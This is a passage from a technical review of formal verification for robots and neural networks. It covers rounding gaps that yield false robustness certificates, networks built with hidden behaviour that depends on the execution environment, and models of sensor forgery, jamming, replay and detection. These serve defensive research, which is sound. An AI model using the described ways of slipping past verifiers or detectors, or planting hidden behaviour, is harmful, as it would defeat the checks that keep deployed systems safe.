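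A verifier can be correct over the real numbers and still certify an output that the deployed network doesn't produce. Suppose a network outputs "obstacle" if the sum of $10^8$, $1$ and $-10^8$ exceeds 0.5, and "clear" otherwise. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first computes the interval from 1 to 1, which outward rounding doesn't widen because every step is exact, so it certifies "obstacle". A deployed network that adds from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gets 0 and outputs "clear". Running the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic doesn't help, since it computes 1 in either order.

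Interval arithmetic would be practically sound if it followed the deployed order and precision. It would place $10^8+1$ between $10^8$ and $10^8+8$, and the final sum between 0 and 8. The interval for the final sum contains both answers, so the verifier would correctly not certify "obstacle". The result would apply only to that order, so the engineer has to know which order the deployed software uses.

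An attacker can exploit this gap. Murray reports that Szász and colleagues gave networks hidden behaviour that depends on the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision. The same network can behave correctly on one machine and misclassify images on another, without any special mark on the input image.

### The first false certificates

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for *false certificates*, where a verifier declares a network robust at an image but the running network misclassifies a nearby one. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and verified them with MIPVerify. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the nearby image with the smallest margin, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors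 changed the network's classification.

They tested 32 images from each of the two data sets on five implementations of the same calculation and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which uses a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The incomplete verifier CROWN certified none of the darkened digit images, so these could not expose a false certification. It did certify a network that Jia and Rinard had built to expose one, and they found inputs that this network misclassified on each of the five implementations. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also constructed networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier computed.

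Jia and Rinard argue against compensating for numerical error by verifying a slightly larger radius than needed, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999. They note that nobody has proved that any such margin is large enough, and that the network's weights can amplify the error.

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, regardless of the order of operations. The verifier and the deployed network then agree exactly. This makes the network coarser, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied how to train and verify such networks much less than ordinary ones.

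### Verifying the program instead of the ideal network

Another way to account for the deployed network's arithmetic is to verify the code that runs. A C program fixes the order and precision of its operations, and general-purpose software verifiers can model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works for neural networks.

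One of their examples is SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to the output of each neuron:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x)=\frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

Over the real numbers, a larger input to SoftSign always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The output drops because the exact denominator, about 16.00000286, lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers and the computer rounds it up to about 16.00000381, so the denominator grows proportionally more than the numerator. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing is therefore valid for the ideal network but not for the program.

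Manino and colleagues' benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program has a property to check, and 450 of the properties hold. For functions with one input, they checked whether the property holds by trying every possible 32-bit number. For many of the others, they either built the program so that the answer was known from its construction or ran it on a known counterexample.

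Eight verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier reached the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong verdict for 3 per cent, and no verdict for the rest.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Violations declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
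| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, but PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because they make the tool unsound. Manino and colleagues also help develop ESBMC, which had the most correct verdicts among the tools that made no errors. They state that they ran it without changes.

Size is the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the programs that contain a single network layer but less than 10 per cent in every category of whole networks. No tool solved any of the 35 programs with networks that estimate the motion of aircraft, robots and oscillators. Calls to standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, caused many of the wrong verdicts. When Manino and colleagues supplied one library's source code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no errors on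 the affected programs. CPAChecker and PeSCo produced more verdicts with the same code, but most of them were wrong.

Manino and colleagues also ran older and newer versions of ESBMC. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong verdicts and the 2024 version gave none, after an earlier edition of the benchmark had exposed a programming error in an unrelated part of the tool. The 2025 version got 231 programs right and ten wrong, and the 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong. So even if a verifier is sound in theory, its next release may not be.

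Rounding can remove a violation as well as create one. When networks were converted to C, two of the 208 properties that earlier verifiers had refuted for the ideal networks had no counterexample that still worked.

### A certificate with an allowance for rounding

Murray takes a third approach and keeps the proof about the ideal network, but subtracts a bound on how far the deployed network can depart from it. The starting point is a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin at an image is $m(x)$, it can fall by at most $Lr$ within the radius $r$, so the ideal network is robust if

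$$m(x)>Lr$$

If the margin is 0.6, the constant is 2 and the radius is 0.25, the margin can fall by at most 0.5, so the image passes. The check takes milliseconds because the engineer computes the constant once for the whole network.

A larger $L$ can't account for rounding. Two inputs may be almost identical and still produce outputs that differ by a fixed rounding error, so the change divided by the distance has no upper limit. Murray therefore adds a separate term:

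$$\hat m(x)-Lr-(E_{\mathrm{ctr}}+E_{\mathrm{ball}})>0$$

The deployed network computes the margin $\hat m(x)$ at the image. $E_{\mathrm{ctr}}$ bounds the difference between this margin and the ideal margin at the same image, $Lr$ bounds how much lower the ideal margin can be at any nearby image, and $E_{\mathrm{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error at that nearby image. In the example, the image still passes if both error terms are 0.03, since 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.04, but fails if both are 0.06.

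To calculate the error terms, Murray follows the largest possible deviation $D_\ell$ through the network:

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell,\qquad D_0=0$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ limits how much layer $\ell$ can amplify an error it receives, and $\beta_\ell$ limits the new rounding error it adds. If each operation has relative error at most $u$, the rounding error in a sum of $n$ products is at most $(1+u)^n-1$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero. This limit holds for every order of addition. For the sum of $10^8$, $1$ and $-10^8$, the limit is about 36, well above the actual error of 1. A separate check rules out overflow at each layer.

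Murray measured how many test inputs still received a certificate after the correction. The last column uses tighter error terms. To obtain them, the engineer runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures part of the deviation.

| Task | Real arithmetic | With correction | With correction and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
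| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is large on the photographs because they have many more input values and a small radius, so the values that the network rounds are large compared with the change it has to tolerate. On average, the correction was 1.09 times $Lr$ for the photographs and 0.08 times $Lr$ for the 62-class characters. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class character network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

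The correction removed no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but no input received one in 16-bit arithmetic. With 16 bits, a sum of 3,072 products, as in the first layer of the photograph network, may have an error more than three times the total size of the products.

An older tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray compared the share of test images that each tool both certified and classified correctly. In 32-bit arithmetic, the corrected check with measurements kept at least 98 per cent of the share it achieved in real arithmetic on four image networks, and 77 per cent on the photographs. ERAN's method kept 99.6 per cent on the digits but only 1.3 to 70 per cent on the other four, even though Murray had configured it to undercount some rounding errors.

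Both the C programs and the corrected certificates rely on assumptions about execution. Murray proved the theory in a theorem prover, but the certificates are issued by an unverified Python program that handles only networks with fully connected layers and one common activation function. Murray also ran the networks with plain processor code instead of the TensorFlow library, whose 32-bit arithmetic replaces extremely small numbers with zero. An extension of the theory covers that behaviour but not specialised kernels or reduced-precision accelerators.

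### Do only specially built networks fail?

Murray's experiments partly support the view that the known failures don't matter for networks trained in good faith. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes real arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

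Murray then altered the networks' weights so that large internal values cancel in real-number arithmetic but leave rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered digit network classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. The uncorrected certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal radius, and Murray found a misclassified neighbour for 24 of them. The altered clothing and photograph networks had 204 and 370 false certificates. The corrected check certified no images for any of the three altered networks at the normal radii.

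The uncorrected certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, because the alteration hardly affects anything it checks. Its users therefore assume, without checking, that rounding errors are small. This is a missing assumption $A$ in the transfer from model to machine, and it is false for the altered networks. The omission matters most when an engineer uses a certificate to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier, because the supplier chooses the weights.

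Ordinary networks can also receive false certificates. Jia and Rinard found 82 for networks trained in the usual way, at normal radii, although they finely adjusted the images. Such borderline images exist for every continuous network that is robust at some image of a class but doesn't assign every image to that class. The smallest margin near an image is positive at the robust image and negative at an image of another class. It changes continuously along a path between them, so it takes every small positive value, including values smaller than the rounding error.

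If the robot's engineers trained the camera network themselves, a real-arithmetic certificate with plenty of slack is reasonable evidence, though Murray's failure to find false certificates doesn't prove that none exist. If the network came from a supplier, they need the corrected check. On the digits, that check would lower the share of certified images by a quarter of a percentage point. On the photographs, they would lose more than half of their certificates unless they also took the 64-bit measurements.

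## How do formal models represent tampering, and what can still be guaranteed?

Formal models represent tampering by letting an attacker choose some of what a controller receives, so any guarantee depends on limits to the attacker's access. The corridor robot can still stop in time if the attacker can forge readings from one of its three rangefinders, but it may not if the attacker can forge readings from two.

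### Four choices in an attacker model

| Choice | A weaker attacker | A stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Which sensors or messages are within reach | One of three rangefinders | Every sensor on a shared cable |
| What happens to a value | The attacker blocks it | The attacker replaces it with any other value |
| How often | The same sensors throughout a run | A new set of sensors at every reading |
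| What the attacker knows | The robot's design | The true state and every decision the robot makes |

A blocked reading leaves the controller with less information, while a forged one can lead it to a false conclusion. Blocking is also easier to notice, although a message may be missing because of ordinary radio loss.

A technical condition sometimes contains an easily missed limit on how often an attacker can act. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) assumes that up to $s$ sensors can report any value, and that the set of attacked sensors is unknown but never changes. Suppose an attacker instead forges the readings of three rangefinders in turn, one at each time step. Two readings are unforged at every step, so a controller that votes on the current readings still works. But a method that looks for a sensor with no forged readings in the last three steps finds none.

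A proof that covers every forged value holds whatever the attacker knows, because one of the runs it covers contains the most harmful choice at each step. Assumptions about knowledge do matter in message protocols, where the attacker must not know certain keys, and in games, where the result can depend on who sees what first.

Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, represent an attack only by its effect on the model. A false radio signal and a hijacked cable both become an arbitrary value for the reported position, so one proof covers both. One attack they cite is falsified satellite positioning, which a 2013 demonstration used to turn a yacht's autopilot off course. In January 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert to aircraft operators about jammed and falsified satellite signals.

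### Why a noise model does not cover a forger

Suppose untampered rangefinder readings are always within 5 centimetres of the true distance. After correcting for the robot's own movement, two successive untampered readings can differ by at most 10 centimetres, so a detector raises an alarm at any larger difference. An attacker reports the true distance plus 5 centimetres, then plus 10, then plus 15. No step triggers the alarm, but after 20 readings, or two seconds, the reported distance is a metre too long.

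A bounded noise model rules out this sequence because the total error soon exceeds 5 centimetres. A model with independent random errors gives such a steady drift a probability close to zero. Neither model represents a forger, who can choose each error to fit the previous one.

A detector can restore a bound if it compares the reading with one the attacker can't alter. Suppose an untampered second rangefinder is accurate to 5 centimetres, and the robot brakes whenever the two readings differ by more than 10 centimetres. A forged reading that doesn't trigger braking is then at most 15 centimetres from the true distance, which is the detector's 10-centimetre tolerance plus the second sensor's 5-centimetre error. The worst-case proof applies with Δ = 0.15 metres, which raises the braking threshold from 1.3075 to 1.4575 metres.

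Blocked readings don't fit a noise model either. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot whose planner treats jamming as random sensor failure. For example, the robot might wait at a fork until a sensor shows which branch is safe. If each query fails independently with probability 0.1, the robot eventually gets an answer with probability 1, but it never gets one if an attacker jams every query.

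The planner's model contains exactly the observations that are possible in the real game, but it treats them as random when an opponent actually selects them. Kulkarni and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the situations in which the planner predicts success with probability 1 but the attacker can ensure failure with probability 1.

### Comparing an attacked run with an ordinary one

Xiang and colleagues use the same hybrid programs as the proofs about the corridor robot. Without an attack, the controller begins each cycle with exact readings, $\hat d := d$ and $\hat v := v$. An attack on the speed sensor replaces the second assignment with $\hat v := *$, which lets $\hat v$ take any value. Unlike the model of bounded noise, the program has no test that discards large errors. The equations of motion stay the same, because the attacker can affect the motion only through the controller.

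A forged speed reading of zero is enough to cause a crash when the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, because the braking condition then lets it accelerate whenever the box is more than 7.5 millimetres away. With the correct speed, the box would have to be more than 1.3075 metres away.

Xiang and colleagues call a system *robustly safe* if an attack can't turn it from safe to unsafe:

$$\mathrm{Safe}(P)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Safe}(P_{\text{attacked}})$$

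This is a *relational* property because it compares two systems. An engineer can sometimes prove it without knowing whether the original system is safe, which helps when the physics is too complicated to verify. A weakness of the definition is that a system that is already unsafe counts as robustly safe, because the implication is then true whatever the attacker does.

One way to prove robust safety is to show that the attacker doesn't affect the relevant variables. Two programs are *equivalent* on a set of variables if every run of either program has a matching run of the other, with the same number of control cycles and the same values for those variables at the start and end of each cycle. The first theorem states that the system is robustly safe if the ordinary and attacked programs are equivalent on every variable in the starting condition and the safety condition. This is because any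 attacked run that ended in a crash would have a matching ordinary run that also ended in a crash.

Equivalence is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a program starts with $a > 0$, then repeatedly sets $b$ to 1 and copies $b$ into $a$. Safety means $b > 0$. An attacker who changes $a$ can't make the program unsafe, but the original and attacked versions aren't equivalent because their values of $a$ no longer match.

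### Two ways to prove equivalence

The *decomposition* method compares the programs piece by piece. Suppose a car has three speed sensors and a voting rule: the controller uses the first reading if it equals the second or the third, and otherwise uses the second. If the sensors are exact and at most one reading is forged, the result is always the true speed, so the voting step has the same output with and without the attack. A second theorem extends this to the whole loop, because the rest of the program reads the voted speed and not the individual sensors.

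This proof assumes that honest readings are exactly equal. At a true speed of 2 metres per second, two honest sensors might report 2.00 and 2.01. If the second of the three sensors is forged and reports 0, the first reading matches neither of the others, so the rule selects the forged 0. A single attacker then controls the speed reading, which the three sensors were supposed to prevent. A rule for real sensors has to tolerate small differences, as the median does.

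*Self-composition* handles attacks whose effects spread further through a program. It combines an ordinary copy and an attacked copy in one program, with separate variables, and makes them share every choice the attacker can't influence, such as a driver's decision to brake. Both copies run for the same length of time in each cycle. If the important variables are equal at the start, and a theorem prover shows that they remain equal after every cycle, then the two copies are equivalent by a third theorem. The method can't represent an attack that slows the controller down, because the two copies would then run for different lengths of time.

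Xiang and colleagues applied self-composition to a model of a car in which temperature and acceleration messages share an internal bus. The bus carries one message per cycle, and acceleration messages take priority. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a forged cabin temperature cannot change the car's position, speed or acceleration. The model assumes the one-message limit, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who floods the bus.

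### Anti-lock brakes and the 737 MAX

The other two case studies use decomposition. An anti-lock braking system compares the speed of a wheel with that of the car and releases the brake before the wheel locks. With a single wheel sensor, a forged reading can defeat it. Xiang and colleagues add three wheel sensors and the same voting rule, and prove the system robustly safe if at most one sensor's reading is forged.

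As published, though, the model is unsafe even without an attacker. It can start at a speed of 100 with the wheel stationary, but its safety condition forbids a stationary wheel at any speed above 25. Because the model is unsafe without an attack, the version with one sensor also counts as robustly safe under the definition. The braking rule also appears to be reversed, since it applies full braking when the wheel is slipping too much. The equivalence proof still holds, because it shows only that one forged sensor can't change what the brakes do, whether or not they work properly.

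The last case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor reported a steep angle to the airflow. In two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a failed sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Nobody tampered with these sensors, but the model does not distinguish a failed sensor from a forged one. Xiang and colleagues leave the flight dynamics unspecified and model only how MCAS selects one of two sensors. They then add Boeing's proposed fix, which compares the two sensors, and set the angle to zero if the sensors disagree.

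After the fix, MCAS receives either the true angle or zero, provided at most one sensor is false. The published proof is meant to establish a stronger result, that the fixed system is equivalent to its attacked version, but this is false for the model as printed because that model already lets one sensor report any value before an attack. If the attacker controls the other sensor, both can report the same false angle and pass the comparison. The fix also lets an attacker turn MCAS off by forging one sensor's reading, so an engineer still has to show that the aircraft is safe without MCAS.

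### Games in which an opponent blocks sensors

A relational proof applies to an existing controller. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a game to construct a controller that anticipates attacks. In each round, the robot chooses an action and a group of sensors to query. Chance determines the next state. The attacker sees that state and the robot's choices, then blocks some of the sensors. The robot knows which sensors were blocked, a reasonable assumption for jamming.

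The robot keeps a set $B$ of the states it might be in. After an action, it replaces $B$ with every state the action could have led to, then removes the states that contradict the readings it received. Udupa and colleagues prove that the true state remains in $B$ even when an attacker blocks readings, because a missing reading can only prevent the robot from removing states. The result doesn't extend to forged readings, which could make the robot remove the true state.

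The algorithm looks for a strategy that reaches a goal with probability 1 against every possible pattern of blocking. It starts with all pairs of a true state and a set $B$, except those from which the attacker could win even if the robot saw everything. It then repeatedly discards pairs from which the robot can't both stay among the remaining pairs and keep some chance of reaching the goal. An action is acceptable only if it is safe for every state in $B$ whose pair with $B$ remains.

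From any surviving pair, the robot can always try again to reach the goal. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least 0.1, the probability of failing 44 times in a row is below 1 per cent, and it falls towards zero as the attempts continue. The strategy ensures that the robot reaches the goal, but the robot may not be able to tell when it has.

In their example, the robot must reach state 4. From state 6, its only action leads at random to state 0, 1, 2 or 7. The right next action depends on which state it reaches, because the right action in state 1 is a losing action in states 2 and 7. Each sensor reports whether the robot is in one of the states that sensor covers. Sensor A covers states 0 and 1, B covers 1 and 2, C covers 0, 2 and 3, and E covers 2, 6 and 7.

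| Sensors queried | No attack | Attacker can block B or E | Attacker can block any one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Works | Works | Fails: without A, states 1 and 2 look alike |
| A and C | Works | Works | Fails: without A, states 1 and 7 look alike |
| B and E | Works | Fails: without E, states 1 and 2 look alike | Fails |
| B alone | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An attacker who can block only B or E therefore makes one of the queries unusable, but the robot can still win from state 6 by choosing another. If the attacker can block any sensor, no query guarantees success from state 6.

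Solving the three versions took 4.3, 6.5 and 14.1 seconds for a model with only eight states. The number of possible sets $B$ doubles with every added state, so 30 states give more than a billion. The problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case.

A guarantee "with probability 1" also sets no deadline. Udupa and colleagues use the example of a drone that has to reach a flag before its battery runs out. For the guarantee to cover the battery, each state would have to include the remaining charge, which would make the model larger.

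### Jamming as a place on the map

*DoS-Resilient Multi-Robot Temporal Logic Motion Planning* (Sun, Nambiar and colleagues, 2019) models jammers that disrupt communication without reacting to the robots. Each jammer has a fixed position and radius, both known in advance. Two robots can communicate if the straight line between them crosses no jammed area. The team has to complete a mission specified in linear temporal logic while every robot stays connected to a base station, directly or through other robots.

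Disturbances push the robots off their planned paths, so the planner enlarges each jammed area by the largest possible deviation. If a jammer reaches 10 metres and each robot stays within half a metre of its path, the planner treats the radius as 10.5 metres. A solver then searches for a sequence of regions that satisfies the mission and the communication rule, and a second solver checks whether the robots can physically follow it.

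The resulting plan makes progress despite jamming, whereas a robot that only brakes when its readings are too old has no such guarantee. The plan requires an accurate map of the jammers. Sun and colleagues leave uncertain jammer positions and radii to future work, and a jammer on a moving vehicle would invalidate the plan.

### Detecting forged readings that look normal

Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes (2025), in *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata*, ask how clearly a forged sequence of readings differs from an ordinary one. In their example, an autonomous car follows a manually driven one, starting 2 units behind. At each step, the gap shrinks by one unit with probability 0.1, grows by one with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays the same. To prevent a collision, the controller forbids the rear car from moving closer when the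 gap is 1. The gap then grows with probability 1/9 and stays the same with probability 8/9.

An attacker waits until the gap is 1 and reports that it has grown to 2. The controller then lets the car move forward, and the car can crash. A detector that only checks whether a sequence of readings is possible raises no alarm, because gaps do sometimes grow from 1 to 2.

Fahim and colleagues compare probabilities instead:

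$$\mathrm{det}=\frac{p_{\text{attacked}}}{p_{\text{attacked}}+p_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Suppose the controller receives "same, closer, farther". In ordinary operation, this sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.0089. If the attacker always inserts "farther" when the gap is 1, its probability rises to 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. The detection value is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.0089) = 0.9.

A system is *λ-sensor-attack detectable* if, for every attack strategy that can cause a crash, this value is at least λ at the last moment when the controller could still prevent the crash. An earlier version of the method tested one strategy at a time, so an attacker that strikes at the first opportunity and one that waits for the second needed separate checks. The new method combines all strategies into one graph, with weights that reflect the ratio between the probabilities under attack and in normal operation.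 The shortest path through the graph gives the attack that is hardest to detect. The calculation takes polynomial time, and the two-car system meets the definition with λ = 0.9.

A detection value of 0.9 equals the probability of an attack only if attacked and ordinary runs are equally common. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, the probability of an attack after "same, closer, farther" is about 0.9 per cent. A detector that raised an alarm at this sequence would also raise one whenever the gap grew back from 1 to 2 in this way without an attack.

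The definition covers only attackers who follow fixed rules. An attacker who controlled every reading could replace them all with a random simulation of the system running normally. The controller would then receive each sequence of readings with its usual probability, so no statistical test of them could reveal the attack.

Some methods try to repair suspicious readings instead of raising an alarm. *LOGIC-DIFF* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) combines signal temporal logic with a generative model that reconstructs corrupted data. It guides the reconstruction by computing the smallest change that makes the readings satisfy a set of rules. If a rule requires a distance of at least 0.5 metres, this step changes a reading of 0.3 metres to 0.5, but it leaves a forged reading of 5 metres unchanged because that reading already satisfies the rule. In experiments on city and drone data, the method reduced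 forecasting errors under many kinds of attack, but these results do not bound what an attacker could do with a method that was not tested.

### What three readings buy

Suppose the true distance to the box is 1.2 metres, two honest rangefinders report 1.15 and 1.25, and an attacker controls a third. The median of the three readings is 1.25 if the attacker reports 5 metres and 1.15 if the attacker reports 0. If the forged reading falls between the honest ones, it is the median. So with at most one forged reading out of three, the median always lies between two honest readings.

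The median is then at least as accurate as the worse of the two honest readings. If the honest readings are off by at most 10 centimetres, the median is too, and the robot can use the threshold of 1.4075 metres from the proof about sensor noise. The average gives no such protection, since a forged reading of 5 metres raises it to about 2.47 metres.

With two forged readings, the attacker can report 5 and 6 metres, and the median will be between 5 and 6 whatever the honest sensor reports. In general, the median tolerates $f$ forged readings if there are at least $2f+1$ sensors, because at least one honest reading is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it.

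The count must include only sensors that an attacker has to compromise separately. Three satellite receivers on one car all receive the same false signal, and whoever controls an unprotected cable can tamper with the readings of all three rangefinders connected to it.

In *High-Assurance SPIRAL*, Franchetti, Low and colleagues compare different kinds of measurement to detect false sensor data. From the verified obstacle-avoidance model of Mitsch and colleagues, they generate a monitor that checks whether each new set of values fits the model. If it doesn't, the robot switches to a safe action such as braking. The monitor can accept a forged position that changes in a physically plausible way, so they also compare the satellite position with one computed from wheel rotations. In demonstrations on a ground robot and a car, the combined system detected false satellite signals and kept the vehicles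 from driving into known obstacles.

How far an attacker can shift the position undetected depends on the less accurate measurement. Suppose the satellite position is accurate to 3 metres and the wheel estimate to 2 per cent of the distance driven. After 500 metres, the wheel estimate may be wrong by 10 metres, so the detector has to allow the two to differ by 13 metres. A forged position can then be up to 23 metres from the truth without raising an alarm, and this limit grows as the vehicle drives further.

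### Recovering the state of a linear system

Sensors that measure different quantities can also check one another if the engineer knows how the system moves. The standard model is

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+a_k$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $y_k$ lists the readings of $q$ sensors, and $a_k$ is what the attacker adds to them. An honest sensor has a zero in $a_k$ at every step. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, characterised how many attacked sensors such a system can tolerate and gave an efficient algorithm for estimating its state. They also showed that an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately.

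For exact readings and at most $s$ attacked sensors, the condition for recovering the state is that the readings still determine it after any $2s$ sensors are removed. To see why this is necessary, suppose two different states produce the same readings on all but $2s$ sensors. If the system is in the first state, the attacker can make $s$ of these $2s$ sensors report what they would show in the second. If it is in the second state, the attacker can make the other $s$ report what they would show in the first. The readings are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the two states apart.

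The condition is also sufficient. An algorithm can search for a state that agrees with at least $q-s$ sensors over the whole period. The true state does, because at least $q-s$ sensors are not attacked. If another state also did, both would agree with at least $q-2s$ of the same sensors. Those sensors determine the state uniquely, so the two states would be the same. A plain search over the possible sets of attacked sensors is slow. If 5 of 20 sensors are attacked, there are 15,504 such sets.

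*A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives a simpler rule, that an estimator works if the attacker controls fewer than half of the measurements. This is correct if the state can be determined over time from any single sensor, but not in general. Suppose a robot has two position sensors and two speed sensors, and an attacker adds a constant one metre to the readings of one position sensor. The attacker controls only one sensor in four, but the two position readings disagree and the speed readings can't be used to tell which is right. This robot fails the stricter condition, because without the two position sensors nothing measures position. Replacing one speed sensor with a third position sensor would solve the problem.

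Attackers may also change a controller's commands to its motors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the analysis to attacks on a limited number of inputs and outputs, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition called sparse strong observability.

Noise makes exact recovery impossible, because a small forgery can look like ordinary measurement error. *Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu, Li and Clark, 2022) handles both noise and attacks. The controller is given a finite list of sensor groups that the attacker might have chosen, and the attacker can't switch groups during a run. For each group, the controller runs a separate filter that estimates the state without that group's sensors.

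If some command is suitable for every estimate, the controller uses it without identifying which group is under attack. If no such command exists, the controller looks for two filters whose estimates differ by more than a threshold. It then computes a third estimate without any of the sensors that either filter leaves out, and discards the filter whose estimate disagrees with the third. In a simulation with two wheeled robots, this controller completed a task that an ordinary controller failed.

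Niu and colleagues prove that the task succeeds with probability 1 if the estimation errors stay within certain limits. The filter theorem they rely on guarantees this condition only with a probability that can be close to 1, so without assuming the condition holds, the guaranteed probability of success is below 1.

### Agreement among machines that may lie

Several robots that have to make the same decision face a harder problem than one controller with three rangefinders. The controller decides from one set of readings, but a compromised robot can send different values to different recipients. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that if robots can't sign their messages, agreement despite $f$ compromised robots requires at least $3f+1$ robots in total.

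An example with three robots shows why $2f+1$ isn't enough. Robot A sends an order to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B and C must follow the order if A is honest, but if A is compromised, they only have to take the same action.

Suppose robot B receives "brake" from robot A, and robot C reports that A sent it "drive". A may be honest and C lying, so B has to brake. But A may instead have sent different orders to B and C, both of them honest. C then has "drive" from A and a report of "brake" from B, so by the same reasoning it has to drive. The two honest robots do different things, and neither can discover this in time.

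With a fourth robot, B, C and D each receive three reports of A's order, one directly from A and one from each of the other two. If A is honest, at most one of the three reports is false, so the majority is correct. If A is compromised, the other three are honest and all end up with the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. C could show B the signed order to drive, proving that A had sent contradictory orders. The honest machines can then agree no matter how many others are compromised, provided that messages between honest machines arrive within a known time. A jammer can violate that assumption without forging a signature.

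### The symbolic attacker

Formal verification of protocols that use signatures or encryption usually relies on an attacker model that Dolev and Yao published in 1983. The attacker controls the whole network. It can read, block, delay, repeat and redirect every message, and build new messages from parts it knows. The model treats cryptography as perfect, so the attacker can't read an encrypted message or produce a valid authentication code without the right key.

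The model is *symbolic* because messages are expressions instead of strings of bits. If $\mathrm{mac}(d,k)$ is the authentication code for a distance $d$ under a secret key $k$, the attacker can create it only if they know both $d$ and $k$. A verification tool searches for any sequence of permitted steps that violates the specification. The search covers all ways of recombining messages, but not weak ciphers, guessable keys, or programming errors.

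Suppose the robot's rangefinder sends each distance with its authentication code. The attacker can't change 1.15 metres into 5 metres. But if the rangefinder sent a genuine "5 metres" earlier in the drive, an attacker who stored that message can block the current one and send the old one instead, and its code will still be valid. A symbolic tool finds this attack because its model allows the attacker to store and repeat messages.

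The usual fix is to include a counter $n$ in the message and its code, and to make the controller reject any counter that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. A tool can then prove that the rangefinder sent every pair $(d,n)$ the controller accepts, and that the controller accepts each pair only once. The attacker can still delay a new message, and the controller can't tell the message's age from the counter, so the robot also needs the time stamp and age limit that protect it against a slow link.

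None of this shows that the distance is correct. The protocol proof establishes that the value received equals the value sent:

$$\hat d = d_{\text{sent}}$$

The braking proof needs the value received to be close to the true distance $d$, which also requires

$$|d_{\text{sent}}-d|\le\Delta$$

An attack on the measurement violates the second condition but not the first. A satellite receiver that picks up a false signal computes a false position, attaches a valid code and sends it with a fresh counter. The controller correctly accepts the message as authentic, and only another measurement, such as wheel rotation, can show that the position is wrong.

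## Which sources of error do standard formal methods cover, and which do they leave out?

Most standard formal languages can represent noise, limited bandwidth, finite precision and tampering, but the modeller usually has to add them. Surveys of published work suggest that researchers often don't state their conditions on sensing, and the most detailed of these has no category for roundoff.

### Eight methods and four sources of error

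In the table below, "built in" means the language or its standard analysis already represents the error, "add" means the modeller can describe the error with existing constructs, and "extension" means the language or its analysis has to change first.

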